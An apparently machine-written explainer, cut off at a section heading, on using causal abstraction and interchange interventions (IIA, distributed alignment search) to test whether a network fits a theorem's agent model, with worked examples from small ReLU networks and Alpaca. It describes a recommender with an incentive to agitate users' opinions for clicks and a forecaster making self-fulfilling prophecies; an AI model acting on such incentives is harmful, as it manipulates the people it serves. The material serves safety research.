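# Causal abstraction as a test of whether a neural network fits a theorem's agent model

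## What a theorem about agents assumes, and how a network could be tested against it

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a detailed causal description of a system agrees with a simpler one. The detailed description of a gas might track every molecule, while the simpler one mentions only temperature and pressure. Researchers have recently applied the theory to neural networks, which suit it unusually well because anyone who has a network's weights can inspect and alter every number it computes.

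A separate body of work proves theorems about AI agents using an *agent model*, a simplified description of an agent's options, information, beliefs, utility (a number that ranks outcomes) and rule for choosing. A trained network is a large collection of weights and doesn't come with such a description. A theorem applies to the network only if the agent model describes it, and causal abstraction might provide a way to test this.

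### A theorem about control

The example theorem used here comes from work on causal influence diagrams. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) describes these as graphs of a decision problem in which every arrow stands for cause and effect. The agent sets the decision nodes and tries to maximize the sum of the utility nodes. Chance nodes represent everything else, and an arrow into a decision node marks information the agent has when it chooses. A policy is a rule that turns this information into a decision, and it is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility.

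In a diagram with one decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) first stated this theorem, and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) restated it in a larger framework.

A recommender system can be modeled with three nodes. The system chooses which post to show a user (the decision), the post affects the user's opinion, and the post and the opinion together affect the number of clicks (the utility). Suppose an apolitical post gets two clicks and a political post gets one, but political posts agitate the user, and an agitated user clicks three more times. The optimal policy is then to show the political post, which gets four clicks in total.

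How much of that total does the system owe to changing the user's opinion? Keep the political post on the screen, but give the user the opinion that the apolitical post would have produced. Clicks fall from four to one. Because the two figures differ, the system has an incentive to control the opinion. The general definition has the same shape. There is a control incentive on a variable X when, for every optimal policy, there is some situation the agent can face and some alternative decision d for which

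E[utility, with X as d would have made it] ≠ E[utility],

where E stands for the expected value given what the agent observes.

One half of the proof is short. If no directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility, then either the decision has no path to X or X has no path to the utility. In the first case, X takes the same value whatever the agent decides, so "X as d would have made it" is simply X. In the second case, changing X has no effect on the utility. Either way, the two sides of the inequality are equal and there is no incentive. For the other half, Everitt, Carey and colleagues construct, for any diagram that contains such a path, functions and probabilities under which the incentive appears. The graph therefore shows whether an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is.

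Designers could remove the arrow from opinion to utility by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's original preferences predicts, instead of the clicks the user actually makes. With the numbers above, the best choice becomes the apolitical post, and changes in the user's opinion no longer affect the reward. The theorem does not guarantee that opinions will stay the same, because the definition ignores side effects and an optimal policy may still shift opinions as a side effect. An incentive is also weaker than an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, though intention also requires the same path from decision through outcome to utility.

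### Two questions

This result is grounds for trusting a particular recommender only if the derivation is valid and the recommender is the kind of agent it describes. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal derivation, can establish that the derivation is valid. It cannot test the *applicability claim*, the claim that the theorem's agent model describes a given network, because the network is not part of the derivation.

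The short half of the proof does not assume that the agent chooses well, so it holds for any policy. Optimality enters with the term "incentive", and it matters again when someone uses incentives to predict behaviour. Carey and colleagues write that incentive analysis predicts an agent's behaviour imperfectly and without knowledge of its implementation, assuming the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Graph theory cannot support that assumption, because it is a claim about a machine.

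In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) assume that one or more intelligent systems make decisions in a causal environment to maximise a sum of real-valued variables. They also require that a directed path lead from one node to another if and only if an outside intervention on the first could affect the second. They concede that the agent's utility is "a kind of fiction", because a network with frozen weights receives no reward in use and merely acts as if it were still optimising the reward from training. They defend this fiction by appealing to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and goals because doing so predicts its behaviour well. On that view, it does not matter whether anything inside the system corresponds to the utility.

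One of their examples shows how much the choice of diagram can matter. If developers train a system to forecast share prices using past prices, its answers cannot influence the labels, so the right diagram for training has no path from the answer to the state of the world. Once traders act on the forecasts, such a path exists, and a prediction that a company will collapse may cause the collapse and so prove accurate. A system rewarded in this second setting has an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. A system trained in the first setting keeps acting after deployment as if its answers had no effect, even if they do. The theorem is true of both diagrams, but applying it to the wrong agent model can give the wrong answer, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

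The intentional stance is reasonable as long as its predictions hold. But people most want theorems for situations in which nobody has yet observed the system, and two agent models can agree on every input tried so far and differ on the next. Past behaviour cannot distinguish such models, but examining how the network computes its choices might, provided there is an exact sense in which that computation can count as an agent weighing its options.

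### Causal models, and when one implements another

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a *causal model* as a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of its direct causes. The model runs forward from the variables that have no causes. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the function that normally computes it. The new value then carries through to everything downstream without changing anything upstream.

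A network's forward pass, the computation that leads from input to output, already has this form. Each unit is a variable. Its function takes a weighted sum of units in the layer before and applies a fixed operation such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe a network small enough to follow by hand. It takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has three hidden units:

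Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), Y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The output is Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃). Inputs of 5 and 3 give hidden values of 2, 0 and 8, and an output of 5. The network returns the larger of any two positive numbers.

Here is a simpler causal model that might describe it. Compute the gap G between the two inputs, ignoring sign, then output half of the sum of x₁, x₂ and G. The network is the *low-level model*, L, and the simpler description is the *high-level model*, H. To compare them one needs two translations. A state map, τ, turns a complete state of the network into a state of the simpler model: here it keeps the inputs and the output, reads the gap off as Y₁ + Y₂, and discards Y₃. An intervention map, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the simpler model, so that setting Y₁ to a and Y₂ to b becomes setting G to a + b. The simpler model describes the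 network correctly if, for every intervention i under consideration,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

On the left, one intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the resulting state. On the right, one translates the intervention first and runs the simpler model under it. The two results must match. For example, with inputs 5 and 3, an intervention might force Y₁ to 0 and Y₂ to 8. The network then computes ½(0 + 8 + 8) = 8. The simpler model, with its gap forced to 8, computes ½(5 + 3 + 8) = 8.

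Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues introduced this relation in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) and called it *exact transformation*. Their version covers models with randomness, so the two routes must yield the same probability distribution. They also require every high-level intervention to correspond under ω to at least one low-level intervention, because otherwise the simpler model would contain interventions that nobody could carry out. Finally, ω must preserve order, which means that if one low-level intervention adds something to another, its translation must add to the other's translation in the same way. Without this condition, leaving the detailed system untouched could correspond to intervening on the simple one.

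Their example of a failure is total cholesterol. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but trials that raised it through diet reached contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds that affect the heart in opposite ways. Two diets can raise the sum by the same amount and have opposite effects, so no function from total cholesterol to heart disease can predict both. Total cholesterol is therefore a good measurement but not a valid causal variable. An "expected utility" computed from a network's activations could fail in the same way.

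Exact transformation is too permissive, however. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show that it can relate models most people would call significantly different. A convenient choice of probabilities can hide a difference, and so can a convenient choice of ω, which the definition allows one to choose separately from τ. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example in which the relation holds even though the high-level model is missing a causal link. The list of permitted interventions matters as much as the maps do, because the relation establishes less when fewer interventions are permitted. In a voting example from Beckers and Halpern, 99 voters fall into three groups and a campaign can run two advertisements. A model with only the group totals and the winner is an exact transformation of the full model, as long as the only interventions are on the advertisements.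 If an intervention fixes one individual's vote, it is no longer clear what the corresponding change to the simpler model would be.

Beckers and Halpern therefore tighten the definition in stages. They first make τ determine ω, so that nobody can choose the intervention map for convenience. They then allow every intervention on the high-level model, not just a selected few. The strictest version, *constructive abstraction*, divides the low-level variables into separate clusters and matches each high-level variable to one cluster, which alone determines that variable's value. (In the formulation of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, some low-level variables may go unused, like Y₃ above.) The gap model passes because Y₁ and Y₂ form the cluster for G.

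Lorenz and Tull (2026) observe in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that researchers have not settled which of these relations suits which purpose. They add that neural networks have an advantage over weather systems or brains because their low-level model is perfectly known. The stricter relation is the natural choice for testing an agent model, because a loose one would let almost any network count as almost any agent.

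### Swapping activations between inputs

A real network has too many possible interventions to check, and most would push it into states that no input produces. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) relies on a narrower kind, the *interchange intervention*, which runs the network on one input, the base, while setting some of its activations to the values they would have on another input, the source.

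A network that adds three numbers illustrates how causal abstraction is tested. The hypothesis, or high-level model, is that the network first adds x and y, stores the result at some location, and then adds z. Given 1, 2, 3, the network outputs 6. The experimenter then runs it on 1, 2, 3 again, but overwrites the location with its contents from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the location now holds 4 + 5, the network still adds the 3 from its own input, and the output is 12. If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the location that stores z, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network. With digits from 0 to 9, that means a million pairs for each location, which is feasible. A language model has too many pairs to test them all, so experimenters test a sample.

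*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of tested interchange interventions on which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. It turns an all-or-nothing relation into a score. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy, so any extra information comes from swaps between different inputs.

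Swapping in internal values from another run can distinguish models that give the same outputs, as the network that finds the larger of two numbers shows. A rival to the gap model has a yes-or-no variable that records whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and it outputs x₁ if the answer is yes and x₂ if it is no. For every pair of positive numbers, this rival gives the same output as the network. But when the network runs on 5 and 3 with Y₁ and Y₂ set to 0 and 8, their values from a run on 2 and 10, it outputs 8, as computed above. The rival, with its variable set to "no" by the run on 2 and 10, predicts 3. Whole numbers from 1 to 10 give 10,000 ways to pair a base with a source. The rival predicts the network's output in 670 of them, an IIA of 6.7 per cent, while the gap model predicts it in all 10,000.

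Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present the yes-or-no model as a constructive abstraction of this network, but the arithmetic shows that it is not. If specialists can mistake matching outputs for matching mechanisms in a network with three hidden units, the same mistake will be easy to make when comparing an agent model with a network of ordinary size.

Even if the outputs are the same on familiar inputs, the mechanism matters once the inputs leave that range. Given −1 and −5, the network outputs 2, because Y₃ cannot fall below zero. Someone who believed in the yes-or-no variable would have had no reason to expect trouble with negative numbers, but knowing that the network adds a total to a gap would at least have given them reason to ask how it computes the total.

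Interchange interventions also improve on probing, a more common technique. A *probe* is a second, smaller model that learns to read some quantity off a network's activations. Its success shows that the activations contain the information, but Geiger and colleagues point out that those activations may play no part in producing the output. In the adding network, the location for x + y might happen to correlate with z, and a probe would then find z there even though the network never uses z from that location. The distinction is central for agents because a probe can recover expected clicks from a recommender without showing whether the recommender uses expected clicks to choose its posts.

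The same paper applied the method to networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model built on the language model BERT got 88 per cent of the hard test cases right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46 per cent. The BERT model may have succeeded because it had learned something like the tree-shaped algorithm that produced the correct answers. Interchange interventions gave partial evidence of such an algorithm in the BERT model and none in the LSTM.

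Interchange interventions test only states that some input produces, so a perfect score doesn't show how the network behaves in other states. The experimenter must also specify where in the network each high-level variable is represented. A low score is evidence against the location tested, but the variable may be elsewhere or spread across many units. Finding it then requires a search procedure such as distributed alignment search (DAS).

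### Putting the agent model in the high-level place

A causal influence diagram has no function for its decision node, so it is not yet a causal model. Once the agent picks a policy, the policy serves as that function, and the diagram and its functions form an ordinary causal model in which interventions make sense. Everitt and colleagues use this step too.

The theorem and the test also share an operation. In the recommender example, the political post stayed on the screen while the user's opinion took the value it would have had under the apolitical post. An interchange intervention has the same form, since it runs a model with one variable set to its value from another run. Statisticians call the resulting change in clicks a natural indirect effect. Everitt and colleagues identify the control incentive with such an effect, and Geiger and colleagues note that analyzing these effects relies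 on interchange interventions.

The swap in the theorem replaces the user's opinion, which is out in the world, while the swap in the test replaces activations inside the network. The applicability claim therefore has two parts. The first concerns whether, in the environment, posts change opinions and opinions change clicks. Everitt and colleagues say that their results require these relationships to be known, and that the relationships often follow from how the designers built the system and its objective. The second part concerns whether the network arrives at its decision in the way the agent model describes. Causal abstraction addresses this second part.

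The proposal is to write the agent model as a causal model, H, that includes the steps of the choice, and test whether H is an abstraction of the network, L. For the recommender, H might contain an estimate of the clicks a political post would get from a user, an estimate for an apolitical post, and a choice of the post with the higher estimate. The political and apolitical estimates might be 3 and 1 for one user, and 0 and 2 for another. The test runs the network on the first user but replaces the activations that supposedly hold the political estimate with those from the second user's run. After the same swap, H compares 0 with 1 and chooses the apolitical post, so the network should switch to that post too if H is an abstraction of it. A network that had only memorised which users get which posts could match H on every ordinary input, but there would be no reason to expect it to switch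 after the swap.

If the predictions fail everywhere they are tested, the theorem remains true but has not been shown to apply to this network. If they hold, conclusions drawn from the agent model also apply to the network for the inputs and interventions tested.

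## A small network that computes whether two pairs match

The test is easiest to follow on a network with hand-chosen weights. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues give one with thirteen variables. It takes two pairs of numbers and computes whether the pairs match, meaning that both contain equal numbers or both contain unequal ones. The example has no agent, only a network and a simpler model that the network may or may not implement.

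### The circuit and the weights

The simpler model is a circuit with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each either 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The answer, C, is 1 ("yes") if B₁ and B₂ are equal and 0 ("no") otherwise.

The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Its first layer computes the differences within each pair, in both directions:

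h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

The second layer adds and subtracts these:

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄).

The output is

y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄).

At least one of h₁ and h₂ is always zero, so their sum is the distance between the first two numbers. Call it d₁, and call the distance within the second pair d₂. The whole network then reduces to

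y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂)).

The minus signs in the last layer are essential. With +0.99, y would be zero only if both distances were zero, so the network would wrongly output "no" when both pairs have unequal members. The weight also can't be exactly −1, because the expression inside the ReLU would then equal minus twice the smaller distance, which is never positive, and the answer would always be "yes". A larger hand-built network in *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, uses the same formula with 1 − ε in place of 0.99, for a small positive ε.

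The state map matches each input of the network to the same input of the circuit. B₁ corresponds to the group {h₁, h₂}, and the map sets it to 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal and to 0 otherwise. B₂ corresponds to {h₃, h₄} in the same way. C is 1 if y is zero or less, which after a ReLU means zero. The four units of the second layer correspond to nothing in the circuit, and the comparison ignores them.

### One ordinary run and one swap

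In the input 1, 0, 1, 1, only the second pair is equal. The first layer is 1, 0, 0, 0 and the second is 1, 0, 1, 0, so y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the output is "no". In the circuit, B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1, so C is 0, which is also "no".

An interchange intervention can use that input as the base and 1, 1, 0, 1 as the source. The source also has one equal pair, so its output is "no" too, and its first layer is 0, 0, 0, 1. The network then runs on the base with h₃ and h₄ set to their source values. The first layer becomes 1, 0, 0, 1 and the second becomes 0, 0, 1, 1. The sum before the last ReLU is −1.98, so y is 0 and the output changes from "no" to "yes". In the circuit, B₁ keeps its base value of 0 and B₂ takes its source value, also 0. These are equal, so C is 1, which matches the network's "yes".

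With inputs of 0 and 1, each distance is either 0 or 1, and swapping a group between inputs cannot produce any other value. We therefore need to check only the four combinations of the two distances, rather than every swap.

| First pair | Second pair | Sum before the last ReLU | y | Network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| equal | unequal | 0.01 | 0.01 | no | no |
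| unequal | equal | 0.01 | 0.01 | no | no |
| unequal | unequal | −1.98 | 0 | yes | yes |

The network and the circuit agree in all four cases, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent. This is a proof rather than an estimate from a sample. If a theorem assumed the circuit, this result would settle whether the theorem applies to this network on these inputs and interventions.

### Two ways to break the match

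Those last conditions matter. The network accepts any real numbers, and it is natural to let the circuit do so too, with B₁ and B₂ still recording whether each pair is equal. Suppose both pairs are unequal and d₁ is the larger distance. The sum before the last ReLU is then

(d₁ − d₂) − 0.99(d₁ + d₂) = 0.01d₁ − 1.99d₂,

which is positive when d₁ is more than 199 times d₂. With the input 200, 0, 1, 0 the distances are 200 and 1, and y = 199 − 198.99 = 0.01. The network outputs "no" although both pairs are unequal. With 199 in place of 200, y is exactly zero and the answer is right.

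With a weight closer to −1, the network would fail only at larger ratios. Failure begins at a ratio of (2 − ε)/ε, so reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit from 199 to 1,999. But when only one pair is equal, y is ε times the other pair's distance, so the same change makes y ten times smaller for every correct "no".

Testing could miss this problem. It never appears with whole numbers from 0 to 100, because no nonzero distance among them is more than 100 times another. With four numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, it appears about once in 150 tries, so a tester who used a few dozen such inputs could easily see a perfect score.

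The other failure appears only under an intervention, such as running the network on 0, 0, 1, 1 with both h₁ and h₂ set to 5. The two units are equal, so the map sets B₁ to 1 ("equal"). B₂ is also 1, so the circuit outputs "yes". But the network adds h₁ and h₂ and computes the rest as if the first pair were 10 apart. Its output is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a "no". The network and the circuit still disagree if the second pair is changed to 1, 0. The network's output is then 9 − 10.89 = −1.89, a "yes", while the circuit outputs "no" because only one pair is equal.

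No input can produce this state, since one of h₁ and h₂ is always zero, but the map happens to assign it a circuit value. Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem in *Causal Abstraction* by defining the map only for hidden states that some input produces. They run each input through both models and record which circuit value goes with which hidden state. Their larger network compares three shapes, which gives 81 possible inputs, 6,561 ways to swap one intermediate variable and 531,441 ways to swap both from separate sources. They confirm with code that the circuit abstracts the network under this restriction.

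The circuit then makes no prediction about a network in the state 5, 5, and an agent model established in this way would have the same gap.

### When nobody chose the weights

Psychologists call the two-pairs problem the *hierarchical equality task*. David Premack introduced a version of it in 1983, using objects instead of numbers. Researchers have since used it to look for abstract reasoning in infants and animals, because it requires judging a relation between two relations. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it. Some cognitive scientists argued that the task needs a symbolic architecture and that neural networks would not generalise correctly on it. Neural networks do generalise correctly, at least under standard training with each object represented by a pattern of numbers, but this does not show that they compute the two relations and then compare them, as the circuit does.

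In a trained network, no units are labelled as the variables B₁ and B₂. Geiger and colleagues report that attempts to match these variables to sets of hidden units failed, but that rotating a layer's activations was enough to reveal the circuit. They connect this to neural network research in the 1980s, which found that training by gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting the weights in whatever direction reduces the error) tends to spread information over overlapping sets of units. Neurons that help represent several unrelated things are called *polysemantic*.

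A network with two hidden units shows why the units themselves can be the wrong place to look. It comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, and it computes whether two inputs are both 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, output "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8.

The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees (0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine). The network is right on all four inputs. The sum is 1.88 for (1, 1) and at most 1.28 for the others.

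The high-level model stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then combines them. Suppose the first variable corresponds to h₁. The base input is 0, 1, with hidden values −0.34 and 0.94, and the source input is 1, 1, with hidden values 0.60 and 1.28. Replacing the base's h₁ with the source's gives 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The same swap in the high-level model makes both variables true, so it outputs "true". Because the outputs differ, the network does not implement the model by this test.

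If we turn both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees before swapping, the base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), and turning the result forward again gives (0.60, 1.28). These sum to 1.88 and the output is "true", as predicted. The network is the same in both tests. Each neuron carries a mixture of both inputs, whereas each rotated coordinate carries exactly one. The rotation is an *alignment map*, an invertible function that re-expresses activations in new coordinates so that some of those coordinates can be matched to high-level variables.

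### Searching for the rotation

In that example the right angle was known in advance. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, which the same paper introduced, learns the rotation from examples. The experimenter first chooses a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates to assign to each high-level variable. To look for B₁, the search then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a base input and a source input. With letters for objects, the base might be A, B, C, C and the source D, D, E, F. Run the circuit on the base with B₁ set to its value from the source. Here B₁ becomes "equal", B₂ is already "equal", and the circuit predicts "yes".
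2. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations of the chosen layer.
3. Multiply both sets of activations by the current rotation matrix, R, which is random at the start.
4. In the rotated base activations, overwrite the coordinates assigned to B₁ with those from the source. These coordinates span a *subspace*, a set of directions within the layer.
5. Rotate back and let the network finish its computation.
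6. Compare the output with the circuit's prediction, and use gradient descent to adjust R so that the error shrinks.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to one formula,

h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source],

where I is the identity matrix and D is a matrix with ones on its diagonal for the coordinates being swapped and zeros everywhere else. The network's weights and the circuit stay fixed throughout. Only R changes. When the circuit has two intermediate variables, some of the examples swap both at once, from two different sources.

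The full rotation matrix R gets much larger as the layer grows. Geiger and colleagues estimate that R would have 15.4 billion entries for all the word positions in one layer of BERT. They suggested learning only the directions to be swapped, which takes less computation and is now normal practice. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama adds numbers, describes DAS in this form, with a matrix that has one column for each swapped dimension.

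### What the search found in 2023

The original experiment used a three-layer ReLU network with either 16 or 32 units in each layer. A random vector represented each object. After training on 1.92 million examples, the network answered every test question correctly, including those about objects that were not in its training data. DAS then learned its rotations from 640,000 swaps, in under ten minutes on one graphics card.

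Geiger and colleagues compared the full circuit with two other high-level models that also solve the task. One computes only the left relation, B₁, as an intermediate step, and the other stores only the identity of the first object. The table gives IIA in per cent for the widest subspaces they tried, where each variable gets half the layer. Because "yes" and "no" were equally common, guessing scores about 50 per cent.

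| High-level model and method | Units per layer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations, DAS | 16 | 100 | 57 | 50 |
| Both relations, DAS | 32 | 99 | 67 | 53 |
| Left relation only, DAS | 16 | 90 | 56 | 50 |
| Left relation only, DAS | 32 | 99 | 65 | 50 |
| First object's identity, DAS | 16 | 52 | 53 | 51 |
| Both relations, best group of neurons | – | 60 | 56 | 52 |
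| Both relations, DAS rotation moved to the nearest neurons | – | 73 | 56 | 48 |

These scores are the best of three runs and come from the same swaps used to train the rotation, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works. The gap between 100 and 60 in the first layer is still far too large for that to explain. The network does represent the two relations, and looking at groups of neighbouring neurons would have missed them. In the smaller network, one rotated direction per relation gave a score of 88 per cent, and two gave 97. By the third layer the score is at chance, presumably because the network has by then combined the relations into a single answer.

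The score of 90 for the left relation is odd, because a network that computes both relations also computes the left one. The search for both relations had found eight directions for the left relation that worked almost perfectly. The search for the left relation alone could have used the same eight directions, but it found a worse alignment. Gradient descent can miss an alignment that exists, so a low DAS score is evidence against the rotations it found but only weak evidence against the high-level model.

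A high score is also ambiguous, because the subspace for B₁ could hold either the relation "equal" or the two objects themselves, leaving the rest of the network to compare them. Swapping both objects would also swap their relation, so IIA could be perfect in either case. To find out which the subspace holds, Geiger and colleagues learned a second rotation inside it and looked for the identity of the first object. Their best score was 51 per cent, so the network seems to have stored the relation itself.

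They ran the same check on a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. With 256 directions for each variable, DAS found a perfect match in the ninth layer to a program that records whether the sentences contain a negation and whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But here the entailment subspace did split into its parts, with an IIA of 98 per cent for the identity of a word, so it stored the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. Similarly, a subspace in a recommender that passes every swap for "expected clicks" might hold only facts about the user and the post, from which a later layer works out both expected clicks and something else.

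Because the search is trained on the circuit's own predictions, it could find a match even in a network that does not implement the circuit. To check this, Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the task. In small networks, the search could not raise IIA at all. It could raise IIA once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because a very wide layer has so many random directions that some have the desired effect. They conclude that DAS cannot construct new behaviour from random structure, but their result supports this only for networks of moderate width and only for rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tests non-linear alignment maps on the same task.

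### Swaps that create unfamiliar states

The state 5, 5 in the hand-built network was artificial, since no interchange intervention would set both units to 5. Swaps between real inputs can still produce combinations that no single input does, even though the network produces each part's value on some input.

The hand-built network avoids this problem because its first layer treats the two pairs separately. Giving h₃ and h₄ their source values leaves the layer exactly as it would be for an input with the base's first pair and the source's second pair. In the network that finds the larger of two numbers, a swap can create a state that no two positive numbers would produce. For example, moving the gap of 8 from a run on 2 and 10 into a run on 1 and 3, where the total is 4, makes the gap larger than the total. The network and the gap model still agree in this case, as both give 6.

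Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such states are common in trained networks. In their simplest argument, the natural states of a layer fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point √2 times r from the centre, outside the disc. Swapping coordinates between points eventually leads outside almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They also measured the effect for three widely used methods, including a version of DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model. Each method moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution, even where the model's outputs matched the predictions well.

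This is often harmless because the change lies in directions that the later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues construct a small case where it isn't. Three ReLU units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The third unit outputs zero in all four, so the score depends only on the first two. The experimenter then adds the average difference between the classes to each class B state, which is a common way of editing activations but not an interchange intervention. The network now classifies both states as class A. In one of them, however, the first two units stay at zero and the whole score comes from the third. The experiment appears to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises class A, but the result in that state depends on a unit that is inactive when the network recognises class A naturally.

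The damage can also go undetected. In an extension of the same example, a context signal adds to what a later layer receives. If the signal is weak, the edited state is still classified as A, so an experimenter who tested only weak signals would see a perfect result. At a strength of 0.9, the edited state is classified as a third class, C, although a signal of that strength would not change any natural state's class to C.

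This matters for the recommender test, which replaces the estimate for a political post and leaves the estimate for an apolitical one unchanged. If the two estimates always rise and fall together on real users, most swaps will put the network in a state it has never been in. The result would then be hard to interpret, whether or not the network switched posts.

Grant and colleagues suggest measuring how far each intervention diverges from natural states, and adding a penalty to DAS that moves every swapped state towards the average of natural states with the same high-level values. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, it cut one measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 while IIA stayed above 99 per cent. Rotations that diverged less also transferred better to classes left out of training, and divergence accounted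 for 73 per cent of the variation in those scores. The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but cannot rule them out, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

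## Price rules and city facts inside large language models

The equality network had at most 32 units in a layer, whereas a language model with 7 billion parameters typically has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody knows in advance which token, layer or how many dimensions a high-level variable will occupy. DAS learns the direction of a subspace, but the experimenter has to choose its number of dimensions beforehand. Running the search for every size from 1 to 4,096 would take far too long, and running it for only a few sizes could miss the variable.

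In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues found a way to learn the size as well and applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned to follow instructions.

### Four ways to check a price

Each prompt gives Alpaca a price and two bounds, such as 2.00 and 6.00 dollars, and Alpaca must say yes only if the price is between them. All amounts lie between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars. The bounds are always 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made errors on narrower and wider ranges. Within these limits, it answers 85 per cent of prompts correctly.

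Wu and colleagues wrote down four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- *Left boundary* records whether the price is above the lower bound, and checks the upper bound only when it answers.
- *Left and right boundary* records the result of each check and answers yes if the price passes both.
- *Mid-point distance* finds the middle of the range and answers yes if the price is no further from it than half the range's width.
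- *Bracket identity* stores the range itself and compares the price with it at the end.

Only interventions can distinguish these models. In one example, the base has a price of 1.00 and a range of 2.00 to 6.00, so the answer is "no", and the source has a price of 5.00 and a range of 3.00 to 8.00. In the left-boundary model, the swap sets "above the lower bound" to true. The base price is also below 6.00, so the answer becomes "yes". In the bracket model, the swap replaces the base's range with 3.00 to 8.00, which doesn't contain 1.00, so the answer stays "no". The answer also stays "no" in the mid-point model, because 1.00 is 4.50 away from the source's mid-point of 5.50, which is more than 2.00, half the width of the base's range.

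To find the variables inside Alpaca, Wu and colleagues used *Boundless DAS*. It rotates the 4,096 numbers as DAS does, and gives each variable a block of neighbouring rotated coordinates. The search learns where the block begins and ends. If it runs from b₁ to b₂, coordinate k gets the weight

M_k = sigmoid((k − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − k)/β),

where the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Well inside the block both factors are close to 1, and well outside it one of them is close to 0. The intervention then replaces coordinate k with a mixture, M_k parts source and 1 − M_k parts base. Because the weights change smoothly, gradient descent can shift the ends of the block while it adjusts the rotation. Wu and colleagues lower β during training, which sharpens the edges, and round every weight to 0 or 1 before they measure IIA.

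They ran the search at seven layers and at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. The table gives the best IIA for each high-level model, in per cent, next to the approximate score with a random rotation.

| High-level model | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 90 | 50 |
| Left and right boundary | 86 | 50 |
| Mid-point distance | 70 | 60 |
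| Bracket identity | 72 | 60 |

The boundary models match or exceed Alpaca's accuracy of 85 per cent. This is possible because some swaps put the network in a state where it answers more accurately. The checks appear around layer 10, a token or two after the price, and again at the final token just before the answer.

Alpaca may still use the upper bound, even though the left boundary alone scored higher. As in the equality task, a network can fit both the full model and a partial one, and Wu and colleagues found that aligning two variables at once makes the search harder. They therefore located one or two yes-or-no variables, depending on which model one prefers.

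### Changed prompts, and what the two variables leave out

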